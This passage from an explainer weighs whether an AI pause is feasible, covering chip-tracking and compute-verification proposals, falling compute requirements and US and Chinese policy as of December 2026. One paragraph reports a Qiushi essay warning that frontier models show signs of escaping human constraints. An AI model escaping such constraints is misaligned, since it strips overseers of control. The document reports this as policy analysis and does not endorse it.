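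Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the benefits of AI and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can restrain China in other ways, such as controlling the supply of chips. The fewer chips China has, the less a delay hurts the United States, although a Chinese government that cannot get chips may be less willing to sign an agreement.

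### Would a halt need a surveillance state?

At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks explained why he was calling for an indefinite pause. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years and a "more blunt intervention" was now necessary. According to Constantin, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink who was on the same panel, objected that a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

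People who want a halt usually reply that governments could watch chips instead of people. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Governments could keep a register of where the chips go. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips in data centres should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips and check that the copies matched what the company had declared, without having to search homes or read private messages.

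How intrusive this would become depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. Kaplan writes that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A chip of the kind AI companies were buying in 2023 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 32,000 such chips 90 days, and inspectors could find that many without spying on anybody.

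Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the amount needed falls about sixfold a year. The table assumes a constant rate and a run that still lasts 90 days.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Chips needed at first | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
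| Twofold | 32,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Sixfold | 32,000 | 900 | 4 |

Hodak therefore seems wrong about a short halt but closer to right about a permanent one. If research on better methods continued at its present rate, inspectors would eventually have to look for a handful of chips in somebody's office. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. Their proposed ban on publishing research into stronger techniques would slow the fall shown in the table, but it would restrict what scientists may say to one another.

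Leicht has a different objection. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI development and then resume from a worse position, for example with the same dangers and a smaller lead over China. He prefers a pace that governments can raise or lower depending on how well people are coping. They would still need to know how fast each company is moving, so this approach requires inspectors almost as much as a halt does.

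### Laws and official statements in December 2026

No US federal law limits the pace of AI development. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but Congress has not passed it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three other proposals, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. It describes only one, the SAFE AI Act, as letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That act is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Hinton thinks governments may have only a year or two to act.

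Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a strong law more likely, but the law would normally need President Trump's signature. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the accord's launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

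Chinese officials have talked more about safety than speed. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), the country's economic planning agency said on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage in the life of an AI system. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

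Neither statement commits China to slowing down, and a government can publish warnings while its companies race. But people who make the race argument often talk as though Chinese leaders saw only the benefits of winning. If those leaders have begun to fear a disaster as well, they have a reason they lacked in 2023 to keep an agreement, provided they think the Americans fear one too.
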